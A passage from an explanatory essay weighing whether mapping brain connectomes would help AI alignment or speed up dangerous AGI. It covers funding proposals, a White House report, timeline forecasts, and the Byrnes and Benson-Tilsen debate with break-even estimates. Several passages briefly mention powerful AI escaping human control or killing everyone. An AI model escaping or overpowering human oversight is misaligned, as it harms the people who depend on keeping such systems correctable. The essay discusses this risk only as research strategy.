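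Scale is a bigger worry, because the test covered 10 million cubic microns (0.01 cubic millimeters) and a whole mouse brain is about 50,000 times larger. Payne planned to increase the volume about tenfold each year. At that rate, reaching a whole mouse brain would take nearly five years, even if the team met every target. As of May 2026, E11 Bio had announced nothing newer on its blog than the October 2025 results and the public release of the data.

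### From a proposal to a White House report

In an August 2025 essay for IFP, Marblestone and Payne asked Congress for $150 million over five years to map five small-mammal brains with this technology and publish the results. The National Science Foundation (NSF) would fund a nonprofit with its own engineers to do the work, and the nonprofit would close when it finished.

They chose animals with contrasting social instincts. The five brains would come from a male and a female laboratory mouse, a prairie vole (which forms monogamous bonds), a tree shrew (which is highly territorial and more closely related to primates), and a naked mole-rat (which lives in unusually cooperative colonies). These brains would allow a comparison between species, which the fly work can't provide, but with only one brain per species outside mice, researchers would struggle to distinguish species differences from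 individual quirks.

Under its ambitious schedule, the organization would install its microscopes in the first year and release a pilot volume of ten cubic millimeters, a thousand times the size of E11 Bio's test. It would deliver a complete connectome of a male mouse by the end of the second year and connectomes of the three other species in the fourth. Alignment researchers would join a public event that same year to search the maps for steering circuits.

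The budget works out to $30 million per brain, and $50 million of the total is for equipment that later maps could reuse. Both authors have a stake in this estimate. Payne runs E11 Bio, and Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which set up E11 Bio. They disclose that the new organization would use E11 Bio's techniques.

The idea reached the White House in July 2026 in *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), a report for President Trump by the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The report uses brain mapping as an example of research that doesn't fit the usual university grant, because it needs a large, stable team of engineers and produces data that wouldn't bring any single company enough profit to justify paying for it. It proposes "moonshot infrastructure" to scale up connectome mapping, much as the Human Genome Project did for genetic sequencing.

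The report suggests that a "hypothetical X-Lab" could map reward and motivation circuits across several small mammals. X-Labs are independent research teams that the NSF has begun to fund outside universities. Some of the passage's wording is close to that of Marblestone and Payne's essay, which it cites in an endnote.

Kratsios gives two reasons for making the maps. In medicine, they could help researchers locate the circuits involved in depression, addiction and autism. In AI, they could offer a model for "building more robust systems", based on brain structures that restrain impulses and align short-term behavior with long-term goals. The second reason is a mild safety argument, but the passage doesn't mention Byrnes's fear that a powerful AI could escape human control.

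The report also commits no money to the idea. An attached memo sets federal agencies' priorities for their 2028 budgets. Its list of national missions covers AI, quantum computing, fusion, space, robotics and semiconductors, but not brain mapping. The memo does include neuroscience among the biological fields that some agencies should favor, and it encourages them to fund teams of ten to a hundred people. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) gave agencies 90 days to submit plans for the report's wider reforms.

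Several neuroscientists worried about what such projects would displace. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics*, Jason Shepherd of the University of Utah welcomed large programs but feared that, after deep federal cuts, they would crowd out curiosity-driven research. Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa said neuroscience still needs a lot of basic research before it can produce treatments. Thomas Insel, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, asked why the government should have to choose between industry and universities.

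Lichtman, who pioneered many of the imaging methods, pointed out that connectomics began in universities and would never have existed if everyone in science were trying to get rich. Marblestone and Payne's plan partly answers this, since their organization would be a nonprofit and give its data away. It would cost $30 million a year, about 0.015 percent of the roughly $200 billion the federal government spends annually on research and development, and they asked Congress for new money to cover it. The critics' objection is stronger against the report's general shift away from university grants than against this one project.

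Kratsios notes that many leading biologists in the late 1980s dismissed the Human Genome Project as premature and wanted the money to go to individual grants. The project succeeded, but one success doesn't show that today's critics are wrong. The Transmitter quotes only the medical reason for the maps, and none of the scientists in its article discusses AI safety.

### Whether a human map would come in time

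By 2026, Byrnes was talking about getting a "bare-bones" human connectome in about 2040, or in 2050 or later if money ran short or technical problems arose. Researchers might then need years to make sense of the data, and might want to improve the methods and repeat the work.

Many AI forecasters expect AGI long before that. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026. Its authors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If they are right, a human map in 2040 would be more than a decade late, and even a mouse map at the end of 2029, E11 Bio's target, would be about two years late.

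The timing is tight even on Byrnes's own estimates. He thinks there is a somewhat less than even chance that superintelligence is more than 20 years away. If a human brain map were finished in 2040 and took six years to study, the results would be ready in 2046, with about that same chance of arriving in time. A map finished in 2050 would have a worse chance.

This strengthens an old objection. In 2023, rmorey expected AGI "by other means" to arrive well before whole brain emulation. In the 2026 debate, a commenter who follows emulation out of an interest in brain preservation thought brain maps might help alignment, but probably not by much, because AI that isn't modeled on the brain was advancing so quickly.

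Byrnes replies that waiting until the need is obvious would only delay the map, because microscopes, tissue methods and data all take time to produce, and extra money later can't fully make up for a late start. He adds that alignment researchers several decades from now would want the data too, even if they had found a way to make themselves more intelligent.

Advances in AI might also shorten the schedule. Jain and Lichtman expect AI to drive much of the field's future progress, and software that could proofread as well as people do would remove the largest cost. But people would still have to prepare and image the tissue. As Kratsios writes of science in general, "No amount of intelligence substitutes for the instruments needed to collect experimental data". This is a reason to spend early on microscopes and sample preparation, and to leave more of the tracing to future software.

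Starting to map the brain now can help only if enough time remains before AGI, and Byrnes has conceded that it won't help if language models get there. Mapping a human connectome would therefore help only if language models stall short of AGI or governments hold AI back for many years.

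## 2026: the dispute over whether brain maps would speed up dangerous AI

By June 2026 a startup called Flourish had raised $500 million to find the brain's "core algorithm" and use it to build AI that needs far less electricity. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) reports a valuation of $2.5 billion and names Bezos, Lux Capital and Alphabet's venture arm among the investors. One founder, the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon, created Internet Explorer and later sold a neural-interface company to Meta.

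Flourish is looking for the knowledge that Byrnes most wants people to find late. According to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*, the company will use connectomics and other neuroscience to design new AI architectures, and doesn't plan to make chips. One of its neuroscientists has said they want to collect data "across the nano, micro, and meso scales", roughly from the fine structure of synapses up to circuits of many neurons.

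The company is studying cortical columns, small groups of neurons that run vertically through the layers of the cortex and look much alike across areas. If the cortex runs a single algorithm, anyone who fully understood one column would understand most of what the cortex does. Byrnes also thinks the cortex is fairly uniform, but he concludes that scientists already have enough maps of it.

Flourish's investors are in effect betting against Byrnes, but their investment shows only that some well-informed people expect brain data to pay off. Flourish also plans to measure more than wiring, so its success wouldn't necessarily show that wiring maps were the reason.

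### Astera Neuro and Byrnes's employer

A second large project has a closer connection to Byrnes. In December 2025 Astera (2025), a California research foundation, announced Astera Neuro, a neuroscience program with more than $600 million to spend over a decade. Its chief scientist is Doris Tsao, known for working out how the brain recognizes faces. Foresight Institute's *Steven Byrnes* lists Byrnes as a research fellow at Astera.

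Astera Neuro's main method is to record from large numbers of neurons in living brains and then stimulate them in chosen patterns to test whether those patterns produce the expected perceptions. Connectomics has a smaller role. Astera's *Neuro* describes an atlas of what each brain region represents and how the regions connect, which will help researchers decide where to look. The team will work closely with Astera's AGI program, Obelisk, and will publish its data, code and methods.

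Astera suggests that this work could lead to AI that is "naturally aligned with human cognition". Byrnes wants research on drives to come first, but Astera Neuro's stated aims focus much more on perception, thought and the sense of self than on drives. His connection to Astera is relevant to his judgments about which neuroscience is safe. But he published his case for connectomics more than two and a half years before Astera Neuro began, and he argued for a different kind of research.

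### Benson-Tilsen's case against brain emulation research

In a 2026 LessWrong essay that mentions both projects, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that research toward whole brain emulation is likely to do more harm than good. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead* describes him as a mathematician who worked for seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. He left convinced that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem.

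He would welcome a finished emulation, because an emulated person could think quickly, make themselves smarter and perhaps find a way to stop AGI from killing everyone. But he worries about the research that would have to come first.

Some parts and processes of the human brain are much harder to measure than others. Electrical signals take milliseconds, for instance, while changes in a neuron's shape or gene activity can take hours or days. Scientists will therefore learn to reproduce some of what makes brains powerful long before they can reproduce a whole person. Benson-Tilsen calls these intermediate results partial brain emulations (PBEs). The term covers software, such as an accurate long-term simulation of one neuron, and the methods and knowledge needed to write it.

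A team that could copy the brain's fast electrical activity, but didn't know the slower rules by which neurons learn, could use machine learning to fill the gap, training the missing part until the whole system performs well. The result might behave like the original person for 30 seconds and then drift away from human behavior, because the training found learning rules that work but aren't the brain's. It would fail as an emulation, but an AI company could still use it, since the company needs only its abilities.

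The essay concludes that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the problem would be "quite bad", and that nearly all the benefit comes at the very end. Most projects that make progress will stop within that range.

Benson-Tilsen considers several ways around this. A project could work in secret until it finished, but he doubts that such a large effort could avoid leaks for so many years. It could try to copy a brain without understanding it, but a method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. Or it could leave out learning, but he thinks the result would be a person who functions for about a minute and is about as useful as a language model.

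One commenter proposed emulating flies, then mice, then monkeys, arguing that an emulated mouse would never become superintelligent. Benson-Tilsen replied that somebody else could take the mouse's emulated cortex, enlarge it and train it. The same commenter thought leaks would hardly matter because AI companies are already advancing so fast. But people who hope an emulation will rescue humanity assume that it could do something important that existing AI can't. Benson-Tilsen answered that, if so, the project would have put that ability into a computer, where others could take it, before the project was finished.

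This is a good reply to anyone counting on emulation, but it is weaker against Byrnes's main plan, which doesn't require emulation.

The essay makes a partial exception for connectomics. Benson-Tilsen says he believes "a little bit" that connectomics could be net-helpful, because it doesn't try to reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithm, and he cites Byrnes's 2023 post. He adds that he is no expert in neuroscience and formed most of these opinions recently. In the comments he is less favorable, saying that publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build.

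### What Byrnes disputes

Byrnes mostly agrees with the essay. If someone announced an emulation project and gave no details, he would guess that it was harmful. He had already written in 2023 that work toward emulation would teach people enough to build brain-like AGI before emulation itself. He objects to judging connectomics by the same general argument, and thinks people should ask what each project would reveal.

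Byrnes repeats that a map of the cortex is a snapshot, which might show what an animal knows but not how it works out something new, which is the dangerous knowledge. Language models can already apply existing knowledge extremely well, so a crude emulation that could do only this would add little danger.

Byrnes also doesn't think anyone could get the dangerous part by copying cells blindly. Even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating a chip's individual transistors. Engineers who want to reproduce Pong have to understand its logic, and he thinks the same is true of the cortex. Another commenter pointed out that researchers can read every activation inside a language model and still have no theory of how it thinks.

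Benson-Tilsen had asked whether human cortex might differ enough from mouse cortex that a map of human cortex would suggest new ideas. Byrnes doubts that a whole-brain project would measure anything about a cortical column that a small laboratory hadn't measured long before. Thousands of studies have tried to learn everything about the cells and receptors in some circuit found throughout the cortex. Scientists also have atlases of gene activity for the cell types of the mouse cortex. He thinks most of the information Benson-Tilsen wants to protect is already public.

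That is plausible for the layout of a column. It is less certain for the rules that govern how its connections change, since the map of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain helped researchers explain how one circuit learns. Byrnes's argument also doesn't explain why thousands of studies haven't revealed the algorithm. Scientists may have enough data but lack the right theory, in which case another map would change little. Or they may lack a particular kind of data that Flourish's measurements might supply.

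In his other main argument, Byrnes says that safety researchers often publish knowledge that alignment requires without noticing that building AGI requires it too. Someone would therefore have discovered it before AGI anyway, and publishing it early only brings AGI closer. He argues that reward functions are different because developers can build AGI without knowing how to make it kind. If nobody works on that problem deliberately, it may never be solved.

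Benson-Tilsen agreed that research on reward functions is probably safe and that someone should do it. But he expects it to fail, partly for the same reason that it is safe. He thinks researchers can't know what a very intelligent mind will end up wanting unless they understand whether its values survive as it learns and changes itself. He calls this property reflective stability and doubts that anyone can understand it without studying how intelligence works.

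Byrnes answered that people hand the world to the next generation without solving reflective stability for their children. They try to raise decent people and accept that they can't predict every decision their children will make. He hopes for an AI with a good disposition in the same sense. Benson-Tilsen replied that children share human values because they are human, and that giving such values to a mind built from scratch is a different task.

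Neither Benson-Tilsen nor Byrnes has shown that he is right about this. Benson-Tilsen would need to explain why knowledge of human drives can't help until researchers understand intelligence itself. Byrnes's comparison works only if the drives that make people decent would have a similar effect in a machine, which he doubts. If Marblestone is right that rewards explain much of human intelligence, research on rewards is less safe than either man thinks.

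### Whether funders can recognize a safe project

Benson-Tilsen objects more broadly to the kind of argument Byrnes is making. AI safety researchers have often said that a small boost to capabilities would bring a large gain in alignment, and he thinks the results have been bad. Connectomics reminds him of the plan to build frontier AI systems to study their safety. He adds that grantmakers failed to foresee that plan's harm and funded it.

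He compares the funder to a used-car buyer. The lot probably has a good deal somewhere, but a buyer who can't tell which car it is should go elsewhere. So he thinks the bad record of similar cases should count heavily against a project, even after a funder has examined the case for it.

Byrnes calls this an overreaction. By the same reasoning, he says, people could dismiss every warning of catastrophe because earlier prophecies failed. He thinks the harm of bringing AGI closer should be counted as "high but not infinite", since almost any published work on alignment carries some risk of doing so. His example was a paper that Benson-Tilsen co-authored on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Benson-Tilsen agreed that the paper failed his standard and said that it probably shouldn't have been published.

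Some of Byrnes's own remarks support the other side. He says that almost everyone he can think of who is trying to invent a more powerful successor to language models presents the work as good for safety. He believes most of them are sincere, and expects them to convince their friends, colleagues and regulators as they have convinced themselves. He was arguing that governments are so unlikely to regulate such research that regulation isn't worth discussing. But if sincere experts so often misjudge their own work, a funder has reason to worry that Byrnes has misjudged connectomics.

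Still, a funder can check some of Byrnes's claims, because he names the brain regions he wants mapped and the kind of circuit he expects to find there. A funder worried about mapping the cortex could pay for maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem alone, or keep the cortical data private. Marblestone and Payne's proposal would do neither, because it calls for maps of complete brains and for public data.

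The two men also disagree about how much each lost year matters. It matters a great deal to Benson-Tilsen, because he thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay AGI considerably. Byrnes thinks a long halt is extremely unlikely, because it would mean policing basic research everywhere. He notes that basic research that might lead to cheap uranium enrichment is still legal in every country.

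### A break-even example

Toward the end of the exchange, Benson-Tilsen suggested that they make up numbers to find where they disagreed most. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a mapping project reveals something that brings AGI forward by two years. Suppose also that losing those two years would lower the chance of a good outcome by 5 percentage points. The expected loss is:

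0.02 × 5 = 0.1 percentage points

Now suppose that if researchers learned how human social drives work in time to use the knowledge, the chance of a good outcome would rise by 2 percentage points. The project breaks even if the chance of learning this in time is:

0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.05, or 5 percent

The answer depends heavily on the risk of speeding up AGI:

| Chance that the project brings AGI forward by two years | Expected loss, in percentage points | Chance of useful alignment knowledge needed to break even |
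|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 40% | 2.0 | 100% |

Byrnes would choose something like the top row. He says that even his ideal connectomics project carries a low risk of bringing AGI closer, but that it is "pretty likely" to teach people something important about alignment. Benson-Tilsen gave an example in which a project shortens a 30-year pause to 28 years and adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of solving alignment within a decade, though he warned that these might be straw numbers. The example treats the loss of two years as certain, so it leaves out the question that matters most to Byrnes, which is how likely the project is to bring AGI closer.

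If a map can neither help nor harm until it is finished, one that arrives after AGI mostly just wastes money. But if Benson-Tilsen is right, early data and tools can do harm, while the benefit Byrnes expects requires a finished map and years of follow-up experiments. Suppose that in the first row there is only a one in four chance that the map and the experiments are finished before AGI. The project would then need a 20 percent chance of teaching researchers something useful once the work was done, because a quarter of 20 percent is 5 percent.

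### What emulation might be worth

Another LessWrong post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (djbinder, 2026), tries to estimate some of these quantities and concludes that emulation is a poor way to spend money on AI safety. The calculations are rough, and djbinder relied heavily on the AI model Claude to make them.

The post estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. This figure comes partly from a list of 20 major advances in deep learning. In that list, djbinder sees strong influence from neuroscience on only two advances, the original idea of a neural network and an early design for processing images. If losing two years means a loss of 5 percentage points, as in the example above, losing one day means a loss of about 0.007 points. The project would then break even if it had about a one in 300 chance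 of producing useful alignment knowledge.

The estimate supports Byrnes on the size of the risk, but it assumes the future will resemble the past. Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience, but he thinks this is because neuroscientists haven't got very far. He thinks a project close to success would have much more to offer.

On the benefits, djbinder argues that emulation will almost certainly come after AGI. Even if a superintelligent AI did the research, the first human emulation would probably take at least about a year, because scientists would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice, and slice and scan a human brain. Each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at no more than about five times human speed. Byrnes had suggested that emulations might spend centuries of subjective time on alignment,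 but at five times human speed, each century would take 20 years.

Emulations could therefore matter, djbinder thinks, mainly if governments halted AI development and kept the halt in place until emulations were ready. The post puts the chance of such a halt, in a world where emulations would also be useful, at 1 percent. In that world, having emulations before the halt collapsed would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Spending $100 million now would make that success only 0.3 percentage points more likely, because it would speed up the work by just over a week. Multiplying these gives the expected benefit:

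0.01 × 0.003 × 10 = 0.0003 percentage points

That is a reduction of three in a million. The inputs are guesses, and if the chance of a useful halt were 10 percent, the benefit would be ten times larger.

This counts against Byrnes's separate argument that brain maps could help emulation arrive before other forms of AGI, but it has much less bearing on using maps to understand drives. djbinder notes that any useful findings about reward circuits would come long before anyone finished an emulation.

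The post also expresses doubt that researchers need an emulation to study human values, since language models have learned a great deal about those values from human writing and researchers can interview living people. Byrnes, however, wants a map as a way to find the circuits that make people care about one another, and neither source would provide that.
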